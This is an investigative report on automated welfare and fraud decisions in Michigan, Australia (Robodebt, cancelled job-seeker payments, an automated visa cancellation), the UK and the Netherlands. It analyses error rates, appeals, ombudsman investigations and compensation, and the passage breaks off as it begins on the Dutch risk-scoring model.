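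By 27 July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. Almost half of the closed cases involved ineligible claimants, compared with 39% in the first rollout. That share may well rise, because eligible people tend to answer quickly, while HMRC has to wait at least two months before it can end benefit for a claimant who doesn't reply. In the first rollout, the ineligible share of closed cases rose from 8% at the end of December to 41% two months later.

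Even so, about half of the people in the cases closed so far had to prove their eligibility because of a misleading match. HMRC expects to save less than the £350 million it forecast in 2024. To make up some of the difference, it proposes to go back to searching a longer period of travel, this time checking for absences that ended before the claim began.

### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The state wanted it to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to a University of Michigan explainer (2024). Until August 2015, MiDAS could determine that someone had committed fraud and impose a penalty without anyone looking at the case. It also reviewed old claims, some from as early as 2007, as Government Technology reports.

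MiDAS compared the earnings claimants reported with those their employers reported. Employers often reported wages by the quarter, while people claimed benefit by the week, so the agency spread the wages evenly over the quarter. Suppose a man earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses his job and claims benefit for the other seven weeks. Averaging gives him $600 in every week of the quarter, so he appears to have hidden $4,200 of earnings while claiming, although he earned nothing in those weeks.

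Other mismatches were just as innocent. Northern Express describes a woman named Martin who had a part-time job while she claimed benefits. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she halved each payment and reported that as her weekly income, while the employer reported what she actually earned each week. The numbers differed, and MiDAS found fraud without human review. Martin needed a year and a half to clear her name, and learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

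Michigan's state fund for penalties and interest from people accused of fraud grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

### Where the 93% comes from

MiDAS is best known for an error rate of 93%, which comes from a partial review in 2016. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state had reviewed 22,427 of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged, and that 20,965 of those reviewed turned out not to be fraud.

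Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, pressed the state to review the rest. The results are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| Fraud findings that nobody appealed | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

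So the better figure for the fully automated findings is 85%. If all the cases in the partial review were among the 40,195, the state reversed about 74% of the remaining automated findings. The agency doesn't explain why its final count is higher than the 53,633 reported earlier.

The usual figure of 40,000 people wrongly accused is also uncertain. In May 2017 the agency gave about 40,000 as the number of people whose cases it was reviewing, which included people whose findings were right. By August it had raised that number to 49,910. If wrong findings were spread evenly among these people, about 35,000 of them had at least one.

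The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. MiDAS had little basis for judging intent, because a wage record can show that two numbers differ but not why. The 70% figure is a reasonable measure of false fraud accusations, but the share of people who owed nothing would be much lower.

The state also had to reverse some findings because it lacked evidence. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) breaks down 6,872 reversals in cases where staff had been involved. In 72% of them, the original finding depended on averaging wages, a practice that the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many employers were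 reluctant to do. Some of these claimants may have hidden earnings, but the agency couldn't prove it. Another 15% followed new information from the claimant.

The agency doesn't say how it chose which cases to refer to investigators, and those cases may have differed from the others from the start. Their lower rate therefore doesn't prove that investigators caught half of the software's mistakes. Investigators also worked from the same averaged wages, and thousands of findings in their cases still relied on those averages.

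The agency said that after August 2015 only trained staff made fraud findings. But in May 2016 a lawyer at the Sugar Law Center told Michigan Public (2016) that the state "continues to auto-adjudicate fraud cases".

### Appeals against MiDAS

Claimants pursued 4,955 cases from the MiDAS period, about 7% of the total, to a conclusion on appeal. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found fraud affirmed in only 8% of appeals, and calls this a "92% error rate". The 92% is an overturn rate for appealed cases, and its closeness to the 93% from the partial review is a coincidence.

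If the 8% applies to all 4,955 cases, appeals proved about 7% of the fraud findings wrong and confirmed fewer than 1%. On that evidence alone, the true error rate could have been anywhere from 7% to 99%. With the later review included, it was about 72%. People who appealed had somewhat stronger cases, but most of those who didn't appeal had also been wrongly accused. In Medicare Advantage, by contrast, the overturn rate was above 80%, but the audited error rate was only about 13%.

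Michigan's administrative law judges reversed or changed 41% of all the unemployment agency's decisions in the year to September 2016. That figure covers every kind of dispute, so it would have been an even poorer guide to how often MiDAS was wrong.

Many people did not appeal because they didn't learn in time that they needed to. Open Minds reports that in April 2016 the state auditor found the agency had failed in 2014 to give proper notice to people accused of fraud, which kept them from appealing before the deadline. Those who found out later faced another obstacle, because the governor's office said state law prevented it from reviewing cases more than a year old. Levin replied that, according to the US Department of Labor, the limit did not apply where the state had broken federal rules.

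### Refunds and the settlement

The full review led to $20.8 million in refunds. Many people whose findings the state reversed were not owed a refund, because the agency had never collected the penalty. Of the 6,872 reversals the agency analysed in May 2017, only 13% required a refund.

Bauserman, a class action filed in 2015, sought compensation on different grounds. It concerned people who had to pay, or whose tax refunds the state seized, without a chance to be heard. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* reports that in 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited the case to people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015. That excluded anyone who lost a tax refund in February 2015, even if the accusation was baseless. InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* reports that one of the claimants' lawyers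 had worried about people going back a decade who "don't have a remedy".

The state agreed in October 2022 to pay $20 million. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval in January 2024. Payments were due by the end of March, more than eight years after MiDAS stopped issuing findings on its own. A lawyer for the claimants told Bridge Michigan that everyone in the class would receive more than they had lost, and that those who had suffered a traumatic event because of the accusation would receive substantial extra payments.

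The two sides identified 8,205 eligible people, and 3,206 of them filed claims.

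## Robodebt: tribunal rulings that did not stop an unlawful scheme

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government averaged people's wages over a whole year in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. It continued for more than two years after a tribunal ruled that this averaging could not prove a debt. Michigan's MiDAS also averaged wages, but over a quarter, to decide whether people had hidden earnings.

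Robodebt's software matched records and did simple arithmetic, without machine learning. Staff calculated the debts in the first year, an online system took over in July 2016, and from early 2017 staff had to step in before averaging was used. So only some of the debts were strictly automated decisions, but the same rule applied throughout.

The Department of Human Services paid benefits and ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefit law. The fullest account of what they did is the 2023 report of a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to give evidence. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet has released a chapter-by-chapter summary of the report.

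### How averaging created debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed only what employers had paid the person over the year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the scheme spread the yearly total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported. If the average was higher, Human Services invited the person to explain. Anyone who failed to show that their figures were right received a demand for repayment.

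Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all. She then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Under a simplified rule, the benefit is A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. Averaging her income over the year assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, which would entitle her to only A$100 in benefit. Human Services therefore demands A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, although she owes nothing.

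She could disprove the debt with old payslips, but the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, and many people never replied. In a pilot with 2,600 people, about 60% did not respond, far more than the department had assumed. HMRC's child benefit checks had the same weakness, because they also counted a failure to reply against the claimant.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay never changes. Before Robodebt, officials did not use it often, and when they did, they usually had the person's agreement and other evidence that their income had been regular. Robodebt dropped those conditions.

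### How many debts, and how many were wrong

Before the launch, Human Services had evidence that averaging was unreliable. In a 2014 analysis, just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand. That figure includes small differences as well as debts that should not have existed, so it doesn't show how many people owed nothing.

The public argument in early 2017 was instead about a "20% error rate". Critics took this figure from the department's statement that about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 led to a debt. The 20% measured only how often a letter led to no debt, so the woman in the example would have been counted in the 80%. In the next version of the scheme, about 48% of the people who received a letter had no debt.

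Counts of those affected vary. The New Daily (2023) reports 433,000 victims and more than A$750 million wrongly recovered from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, reports about 430,000 refunded debts. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, which may include people whose debts did not depend on averaging. In the three financial years from 2017–18, the department used averaging to calculate 52% to 66% of debts.

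### The ruling of 8 March 2017

People who disputed a debt could ask Human Services for an internal review and then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The tribunal had two tiers, and nearly all the Robodebt rulings came from the first.

Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, heard an appeal in March 2017 against a debt calculated by averaging yearly income. The Social Security Act bases entitlement on the income a person earned, derived or received in each fortnight, which can't be worked out from a yearly total unless the person's pay was steady. Carney concluded that averaged tax data alone could neither prove an overpayment nor create a debt in law. He told Human Services to recalculate the debt without averaging, using fortnightly salary records that it had legal powers to obtain.

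Carney ruled the same way four more times that year. In September he learned that the government would not renew his appointment, though the Royal Commission found too little evidence to infer that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny. Other members made similar rulings. According to The Canberra Times, the Royal Commission counted 431 cases, going back to 2016, in which the tribunal was not satisfied that an averaged debt was accurate. In another 114, it accepted averaging without considering the legal provisions that might have made it unlawful.

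If these 545 cases are treated as decided appeals, the overturn rate was 79%. But there was only about one case for every 800 refunded debts, so the proven minimum error rate was about 0.1%. The government later cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. Nobody still established how many of the people charged these debts had actually been overpaid, because the department had never collected the evidence needed to tell. The same was true of many of the fraud findings that Michigan reversed.

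More than 545 people must have asked for an internal review, since one normally came before a tribunal appeal. Those reviews were unlikely to expose the fault while the reviewers accepted averaging as a valid method.

### Why the rulings helped only the people who appealed

First-tier hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish the decisions, so the next person with an averaged debt could not know that Carney had already rejected the method, and neither could many tribunal members. Human Services knew about the earlier rulings because it was a party to every case, but it did not tell the tribunal about them. The Royal Commission considered this a breach of the government's duty to litigate fairly.

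Human Services could have appealed to the second tier, where the case would have become public. One of its lawyers examined the March ruling and found no legal error and no grounds for an appeal. Social Services discontinued an appeal against a May 2018 ruling after an internal memo had warned that the appeal would make the question of legality public and undermine the "whole approach" of the scheme. The stated reason for not appealing was concern for the people who had won. The Royal Commission was sceptical, and thought that even a real concern had to be weighed against the legality of a whole government programme.

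The department followed the rulings in the individual cases only as far as was convenient, and went on averaging everyone else's income. It argued that because tribunal members disagreed with one another, it could reject the reasoning of those who ruled against it. This argument has some merit, because first-tier rulings are not binding in later cases. But if the department doubted Carney's reasoning, it could have appealed. In the Royal Commission's view, by not appealing it accepted the rulings as legally correct, yet it kept acting as if they were wrong.

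Few senior officials looked closely at the rulings. The manager in charge of internal reviews admitted she had never read the March decision, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The department's chief lawyer received a list of cases that included that decision in May 2017. In March 2018 a new head of Human Services asked the chief lawyer about another of Carney's decisions: "Did we make an error?" The chief lawyer said no, because the department had based its decision on the information it had at the time.

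Carney had more effect after he left the tribunal. In April 2018 he published an article arguing that the debts had no legal basis. It helped persuade officials at Social Services to consult an outside law firm. In August the firm gave them draft advice that averaging was not permissible. Social Services paid the bill but never had the advice finalised, and averaging continued for another 15 months.

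### What the departments kept from the ombudsman

On 10 January 2017, two months before Carney's first ruling, the federal ombudsman opened an investigation of Robodebt on its own initiative. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023) attributes the decision to a high volume of complaints, so complaint figures did provide a warning in this case, unlike HMRC's.

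The ombudsman's investigation was meant to cover whether the scheme was lawful. Social Services had an internal legal opinion from 2014 that an averaged debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework", but its officials did not mention the opinion when they met the ombudsman's staff on 16 January. Two days later, one of the officials asked for a second opinion from a lawyer who had worked on the first. The second opinion defended averaging as a last resort. The Royal Commission found that this opinion was wrong and that the official had pressured the lawyer.

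In February the ombudsman's office asked for any legal advice on averaging. Officials drafted a reply with both opinions attached, but a senior official decided to leave out the first, from 2014. Human Services, however, had separately given the ombudsman's office a 2015 briefing for the minister that mentioned a need to change the law. When the office asked about this, Social Services sent both opinions on 1 March. It falsely claimed that Human Services had adjusted the process after the first. It also withheld the instructions for the 2014 opinion, which would have shown that the opinion concerned the same process.

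Human Services also had doubts. That January, its lawyers had looked for arguments in favour of averaging and found only weak ones. The ombudsman had also asked for this kind of advice but never received it.

### A report that did "more harm than good"

By March the ombudsman's office had the 2014 opinion, but it still removed the question of legality from a draft, so the departments' concealment doesn't fully explain the omission. The Canberra Times reports that Louise Macleod, who led the investigation, was worried about averaging but could not persuade the acting ombudsman, Richard Glenn, to include her team's concerns. InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reports that Glenn told the Royal Commission he had still doubted the departments' advice and should have referred the question to a tribunal.

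The office's April 2017 report criticised the department's planning and its confusing communication with staff and claimants, but did not decide whether averaging was lawful. The head of Social Services asserted in a letter, included as an appendix, that the scheme was operating lawfully. He did not know about the 2014 opinion and had not checked.

Ministers and officials then cited the ombudsman's investigation as an endorsement. A minister who took over in December 2017 was told that the ombudsman had confirmed the scheme could calculate debts accurately. The National Anti-Corruption Commission was still misreading the investigation in 2026, when it stated that the ombudsman had "determined" in 2017 that the system met legal requirements, although the Royal Commission had criticised the ombudsman's office for not settling that question.

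The Royal Commission concluded that the ombudsman's investigation "did more harm than good" and gave the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy", The Canberra Times reports. It blamed both the departments, for deceiving the ombudsman's office, and the office itself. The ombudsman could have compelled officials to produce documents and answer questions, obtained independent legal advice, or referred the legal question to the tribunal. Human Services staff believed they were negotiating over what the report would say, and there was no evidence that anyone at the ombudsman's office had corrected them.

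Much the same thing happened in 2019, when a new ombudsman checked whether Human Services had carried out the recommendations. His draft had a section on the scheme's legality. The head of Human Services told him that the legal position was "not uncertain" and that his comments could affect a court case. On 13 March he agreed to remove the section. Two weeks later, government lawyers advised her that the person suing the department had good prospects of winning. She did not correct what she had told him, and his report appeared without the section.

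### How the scheme ended

Madeleine Masterton brought that court case in February 2019, when she applied to the Federal Court for judicial review of her debt. A Federal Court ruling would be public and far harder to ignore than a tribunal ruling. The department recalculated her debt within days, and the Royal Commission found that the department's strategy was to avoid a decision on whether averaging was lawful. In June a second woman, Deanna Amato, brought a similar case.

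Masterton's case forced the government to get proper legal advice. The government's lawyers recommended asking senior counsel, possibly the Solicitor-General, about the scheme as a whole. Preparing the request took five months. In September the Solicitor-General advised that averaging did not comply with the law, and in October another lawyer advised that the government had no arguable defence against Amato.

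On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaging, after two lawsuits had made it impossible to postpone the legal question any longer. The Federal Court declared Amato's debt unlawful later that month, after the government had conceded. The scheme closed completely in June 2020.

### Refunds and settlements

The government cancelled the averaged debts and refunded the money it had collected, including to people who had never complained. Human Services could have done this in 2017. In the meantime, the debts caused great distress. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after receiving demands, and was confident that there had been other such deaths.

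A class action begun on the day of the November announcement led to a settlement of A$112 million on top of the refunds. Lawyers for the victims later appealed because the settlement did not account for what the Royal Commission uncovered. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, which a judge approved in June 2026, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 people had registered, so the average payment is about A$3,800.

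Without a special law, the compensation might have counted as income and reduced some people's benefits. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government promised to exempt it from tax and income tests. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that Parliament passed the bill in September.

The scheme also cost more than it saved. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.8 billion, but the Royal Commission put the actual savings at about A$406 million and the costs at A$971 million. SBS reports that the total cost, including the later settlements, has passed A$2.4 billion.

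### The officials' defence

Two officials who developed the idea in 2014 told the Royal Commission that the government had always used averaging to calculate debts, and that an average was still a fortnightly figure. Neither was a lawyer, and the Royal Commission found no evidence that they knew then that the plan was unlawful. The chief lawyer at Human Services maintained that a decision-maker may rely on the best evidence available. The Royal Commission replied that the evidence must also be good enough to support the decision.

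Scott Morrison put the proposal to a cabinet committee in 2015 as social services minister and later became prime minister. He rejected every finding against him as "wrong, unsubstantiated and contradicted by clear documentary evidence". Stuart Robert, the responsible minister in 2019, said he had worked to get legal advice and close the scheme. Both statements appear in RealKM's *Robodebt royal commission findings revealed, individuals referred for criminal prosecution*.

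The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which cleared four of them of corrupt conduct, including Morrison and both the former head and the chief lawyer of Human Services. The anti-corruption commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017, and that Mark Withnell of Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services while officials were preparing the cabinet proposal. It referred neither official to prosecutors, because key admissions made during its investigation could not be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

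### Publishing rulings and strengthening the ombudsman

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made several recommendations that address why the rulings had so little effect. It proposed that the tribunal's successor publish first-level benefit decisions that settle significant points of law or affect policy, and that both departments tell senior officials about such decisions. For automated decisions in general, it recommended a clear route to review, access for independent experts to the rules and algorithms, and a body with the power to audit the systems. The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations it counted, some only in principle.

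The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal in October 2024 and must by law publish decisions that involve a significant conclusion of law or have significant implications for government policy. Carney's March 2017 ruling would fit that description, so a claimant's lawyer could now find one like it. But someone still has to recognise a decision as significant, and short rulings that each reject one debt for lack of evidence might not qualify. A researcher counting those short rulings would still depend on the departments' own lists.

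The Royal Commission recommended a legal duty on departments and their staff to use their best endeavours to assist the ombudsman's investigations, stronger powers for investigators entering a department's premises, and a log of all communication between the ombudsman and departments. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has implemented the recommendations on how agencies respond to the ombudsman. These changes should make it riskier to hide a legal opinion. They do less to address the office's own caution in 2017, when it did not use powers it already had. The ombudsman's 2025 investigations of cancelled job-seeker payments give an early indication of whether the office is now less cautious.

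## Cancelled job-seeker payments in Australia: an ombudsman's investigation

In August 2025 the Australian ombudsman found that two government bodies had acted "contrary to law" when they cancelled the benefits of 964 unemployed people. His office had avoided the question of legality when it investigated Robodebt in 2017. This finding was easier to make because the department responsible had already told him that the cancellations had not followed the law.

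The software applied fixed rules, without machine learning. An official made one part of each decision, and the software did the rest.

### How the penalties work

Unemployed people in Australia usually have to apply for a set number of jobs and attend appointments to receive benefits. The Targeted Compliance Framework, in force since July 2018, sets the penalties for those who don't. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the framework. Services Australia, formerly the Department of Human Services, pays the benefits and imposes the penalties. More than two-thirds of job seekers have a provider, a company under contract to DEWR that sets their tasks and records failures to complete them.

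The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how a job seeker can have his benefit cancelled. If he misses an appointment and his provider doesn't accept his reason, he gets a demerit. After three demerits the provider checks whether he can do what it asks of him, and after five Services Australia checks too. If Services Australia decides that he can, he enters the "penalty zone". The first time he fails to meet a requirement there without a reasonable excuse, he loses a week's benefit, and the second time he loses two weeks'. After the third, Services Australia cancels his benefit, so he gets nothing for four weeks and has to apply again.

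### From "must" to "may"

Until April 2022, the law said that the government "must" impose the penalty at each of these stages. A Services Australia official heard the job seeker's explanation and decided whether it was a reasonable excuse. If it wasn't, the official recorded the failure. At the third failure, the computer immediately cancelled the payment without any further decision by the official.

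On 8 April 2022 an amendment changed "must" to "may". An official who rejected an excuse now also had to consider whether cancelling the payment was the right response in that person's circumstances. The government's notes on the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but arrives later that day. But the software kept cancelling payments as soon as an official recorded the failure, and officials did not consider whether cancellation was the right response.

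DEWR had asked for the amendment so that the law would fit existing practice, and it told Services Australia that no process would change. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how much of the process was automated, and the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the amendment. DEWR later said the amendment was "never designed to support automation of decisions". Services Australia came closest to catching the problem in April 2021, when it asked what removing "must" would mean and said it was "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, DEWR repeated that the bill would only support existing processes, and Services Australia raised no more concerns.

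The same Act required the head of DEWR to issue a "digital protections framework", binding rules on matters such as fairness, transparency and privacy in employment services. DEWR drafted one in 2022 and 2023 but put it off after the Robodebt royal commission, to keep it consistent with planned government-wide rules on automated decisions. By August 2025 the framework was more than three years late. The ombudsman thought DEWR could have issued it and revised it later, and that its safeguards could have reduced the risk of unlawful cancellations. But DEWR said the draft mostly wrote existing protections into law, and those protections had not detected the fault.

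### How many cancellations were undeserved?

Services Australia made 985 of these cancellations between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, affecting 964 people. All of them were unlawful because nobody had exercised the discretion that the law now required. This is a legal error, whereas cancelling the benefit of someone who had attended his appointment would be a factual one. An official who considered each person's circumstances might still have cancelled some of the payments, so the number of people who should have kept their benefit may be lower than 964.

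The framework's software also made factual errors. Two faults kept an estimated 1,165 job seekers in the penalty zone for too long. DEWR's IT staff found the first in April 2020, but DEWR did not release a fix until August 2023. The fixes then caused another fault, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people. Anyone could have shown that these penalties were wrong by comparing the dates with the rules. In the 985 cancellations, by contrast, the dates and the record of failures could both be correct.

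DEWR later re-examined all 985 cancellations. It decided to compensate only people who would have kept their benefit if an official had used the discretion properly. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that DEWR recommended compensation for 603 people based on its own records and asked the other 361 for more information. Only 54 replied, and DEWR accepted 37 of them. A second look at the records added 11 people, bringing the total to 651, or 68% of those affected.

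The real share could be higher than 68%, because about 300 people who sent no information got nothing. If everyone who didn't reply to DEWR had deserved to keep their benefit, the share would be close to 100%. It could also be lower, because DEWR had to guess what an official would have decided up to three years earlier, under a law that did not list what the official should consider.

### Who lost their benefit

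First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with 16% of the people using providers' services over roughly the same period. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy. The software treated everyone with a recorded third failure the same way, so the overrepresentation of First Nations people must have arisen earlier, for example in who received demerits or whose excuses officials accepted. Officials' discretion was the last opportunity to take people's circumstances into account, but they never used it.

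Many of the providers' earlier decisions were doubtful. When a provider reports a failure in the penalty zone, Services Australia investigates it even if the job seeker doesn't appeal. It investigated 18,170 such failures between April 2022 and July 2024 and rejected 27% of them after talking to the job seeker. Since job seekers didn't choose which cases to contest, this figure is closer to an error rate than most overturn rates are. But it includes cases where the provider may not have known the facts. Over a slightly shorter period, 21% of the rejections were due to a medical condition, another 21% were due to confusion about the requirement, and only 7% were cases where there was no failure.

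The demerits that put people in the penalty zone had less protection. Services Australia does not review them, and sends anyone who disputes one back to the provider or DEWR. DEWR's desk checks removed 19% of recorded failures by people heading towards the penalty zone. Errors add up because penalties depend on accumulated demerits. If one demerit in five were unjustified and the errors were random, only about a third of people with five demerits would have deserved all five.

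### How the fault came to light

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July. If the cancellations happened at a steady rate, about 360 of the 985 came after the lawyers' first warning. The ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September 2023, but he was clear that it knew enough to stop by March. In his view, it chose to let job seekers bear the risk that the decisions were unlawful.

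DEWR did not announce the July pause. In September it also paused cancellations under a separate rule that applies to people who fail to get back in touch within four weeks of being told to. The software cancelled another 45 people's payments under this rule after the head of DEWR decided to pause cancellations.

DEWR staff briefed the ombudsman's office on 27 November 2024. The next day, DEWR said in a data release that some cancellations "may have been applied incorrectly". The head of DEWR wrote to the ombudsman on 4 December, and the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), the national body for welfare organisations, complained to the ombudsman two days later. ACOSS (2025) describes the investigation the ombudsman announced in February as a response to its complaint. The complaint may well have helped prompt the investigation, but by then DEWR had known about the fault for over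 a year.

### Why complaints and appeals didn't reveal it

Neither of the ombudsman's reports mentions an individual complaint or appeal that exposed the fault. People made 11,652 complaints about the employment services between July 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 94% were about providers, mostly about poor service. DEWR could not tell the Commonwealth Ombudsman how many provider decisions people had challenged or how the complaints about providers had ended, so nobody can calculate an appeal or overturn rate from these complaints.

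A person whose benefit was cancelled could ask for an internal review and then go to a tribunal, but the standard letter mentioned the right to a review only in small print. The only reason the letter gave for the cancellation was the lack of a reasonable excuse. Officials were supposed to explain appeal rights by telephone, but in one of the four recorded investigations that the ombudsman's staff viewed, the official didn't.

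Suppose the man in the earlier example missed his appointment because a bus didn't come, and the official didn't believe him. On review he would argue about the bus. If the reviewer believed him, he would get his benefit back, and the file would show only a disagreement about an excuse. If not, the cancellation would probably stand. To raise the real problem, he would have had to know that the law had changed and that the official had skipped a step, and he couldn't have learned either from the letter.

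Internal checks were no more likely to find the fault. Services Australia's quality checkers looked for decisions that the law didn't support, but the agency believed automatic cancellation was lawful. A tribunal could have noticed the missing step, but it would have had few opportunities because there were fewer than 40 cancellations a month across the country.

### Mr D's visa

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes how a complaint from a man whom it calls Mr D exposed an automated error at the Department of Home Affairs, which handles immigration. The department had refused him a protection visa, and he had appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. One division overturned the refusal and told the department to decide again. Three months later, a second division, which was dealing with his family's applications, ruled that it had no power to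 hear his case because the first had already decided it.

The department recorded that the second division had no power to hear the case, but not why. In October 2023 its system therefore treated Mr D as if he had never made a proper appeal, and automatically cancelled the bridging visa that let him stay while he waited. His employer suspended him, and his family lost its only income.

Mr D's lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision, which showed the mistake. The department told him to apply for a new bridging visa. It refused his first application on the incorrect ground that he had no valid visa application pending. It refused his second because the cancellation had not been revoked, but that was only because the department had not checked its own records. When Mr D complained, the department said that it could not review a decision once made and that he should stop sending new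 complaints about the matter. It granted his third application after the family had gone more than two months without income.

Mr D had several advantages over the job seekers. He knew what factual error had been made, and he had a document that proved it and a lawyer. His complaints to the department still did not get the cancellation revoked. The ombudsman found that the department had acted unlawfully and unreasonably. The department agreed to apologise, tell Mr D how to claim compensation, and review how it records tribunal decisions and whether its automated decisions have enough safeguards. The ombudsman did not recommend a search for other people who had lost visas through incomplete entries.

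### Compensation and the return of cancellations

In December 2025 the ombudsman judged DEWR's compensation process unfair because it made people find old information to show the effects of the government's own mistake. DEWR's first letter did not tell them when the cancellation had happened. The 651 people were due an average of about A$1,440 each, roughly four weeks' benefit. Anyone who had also had to borrow money or pay late fees needed to make a separate claim, and nobody had done so by 1 December. The ombudsman wanted DEWR to ask people about all their losses, including stress, before deciding what to pay.

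DEWR accepted the recommendations addressed to it, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025). Services Australia did not accept one recommendation addressed to both agencies, which was to review the automatic suspension of payments in the penalty zone and ideally give people five days to respond before payments are suspended. It said this was for DEWR to decide.

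The 964 people are only a small part of those whose penalties are in doubt. DEWR has identified another 8,546 people who may have been affected by invalid penalties for "unemployment failures", such as losing a job through their own behaviour. The rule on getting back in touch affected far more people. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) reports more than 80,000 cancellations in one year under the rules that DEWR has now restarted. The ombudsman's second report cites a Guardian analysis that found more than 300,000 people had their payments cancelled illegally. At 80,000 a year, that is about four years of cancellations, so the figure probably includes most people who lost a payment under the rule, whether or not they deserved to.

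The consultancy Deloitte completed an outside review in June 2025 and could not give assurance that the framework's IT system was making sound decisions. By August 2025 DEWR had paused all payment reductions and cancellations for breaches of job seekers' obligations. On 26 October 2026 it resumed cancellations for not getting back in touch within four weeks, and suspensions for refusing work. Cancellations for repeated failures, the kind that affected the 964, remain paused, and DEWR expects to resume them in early 2027. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan, as head of DEWR, commits to not restarting them until safeguards are in place, including human involvement in key parts of the decision.

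DEWR began inviting people to claim compensation in October 2026, starting with those identified in records as most likely to be eligible. It now also accepts claims for non-financial losses. But people still have to apply, and the earlier exercise suggests that many won't. The advocacy groups on DEWR's advisory group opposed resuming cancellations in October because they had unanswered questions about whether the process was fair and lawful. According to DEWR, the digital protections framework that Parliament required in 2022 was still a draft when the cancellations resumed.

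## The Dutch childcare benefit scandal: courts that upheld wrong decisions

In Australia the government kept collecting averaged debts after a tribunal rejected them. From 2011 until October 2019, the highest Dutch administrative court instead sided with the tax authority, accepting that parents who couldn't account for part of a year's childcare costs had to repay the whole year's benefit. Anyone judging the practice by how often courts rejected it would have thought it sound.

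The court, which is the judicial division of the Council of State (Raad van State), examined its own conduct in *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021). It concluded that it should have changed its approach earlier, and it apologised to the parents.

### How a small fault cost a year's benefit

About 656,000 parents received childcare benefit in 2019. The tax authority's benefits office pays it in advance, and parents pay the rest of the childcare cost. Their share depends on their income and averaged 38% in 2015. The office can later ask them to prove that they paid it.

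Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000 and the benefit covers €7,000. The parents owe the other €3,000 but have proof of paying only €2,700 of it. Under the "all-or-nothing" reading of the law, they would have no right to any benefit for that year and would have to repay €7,000. Under a proportional reading, they would repay roughly €300.

The Childcare Act did not specify what should happen to parents who could account for only part of the money, and the benefits office chose a strict interpretation. The law also had no hardship clause. The Council of State's advisory division, which is separate from its judges, had warned that a mass scheme like this needed one, but the government didn't follow the advice and Parliament voted down amendments that would have added one.

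Until 2009 the office mostly paid out advances, and it began systematic checks only afterwards. Parents could therefore receive demands to repay several years of benefit at once, adding up to tens of thousands of euros. Some had first been victims of dishonest childminding agencies that claimed benefit in their names.

A government advisory committee later found that officials in the benefits office had concluded by 2013 that it was disproportionate to take back a whole year's benefit over the smallest shortfall. They planned to handle such cases differently, but the plan was not carried out.

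### What the risk model did

From 2013, the benefits office also used a machine-learning model to score applications for the risk that they were incorrect. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. According to Amnesty International, the staff were not told why an application had scored highly.

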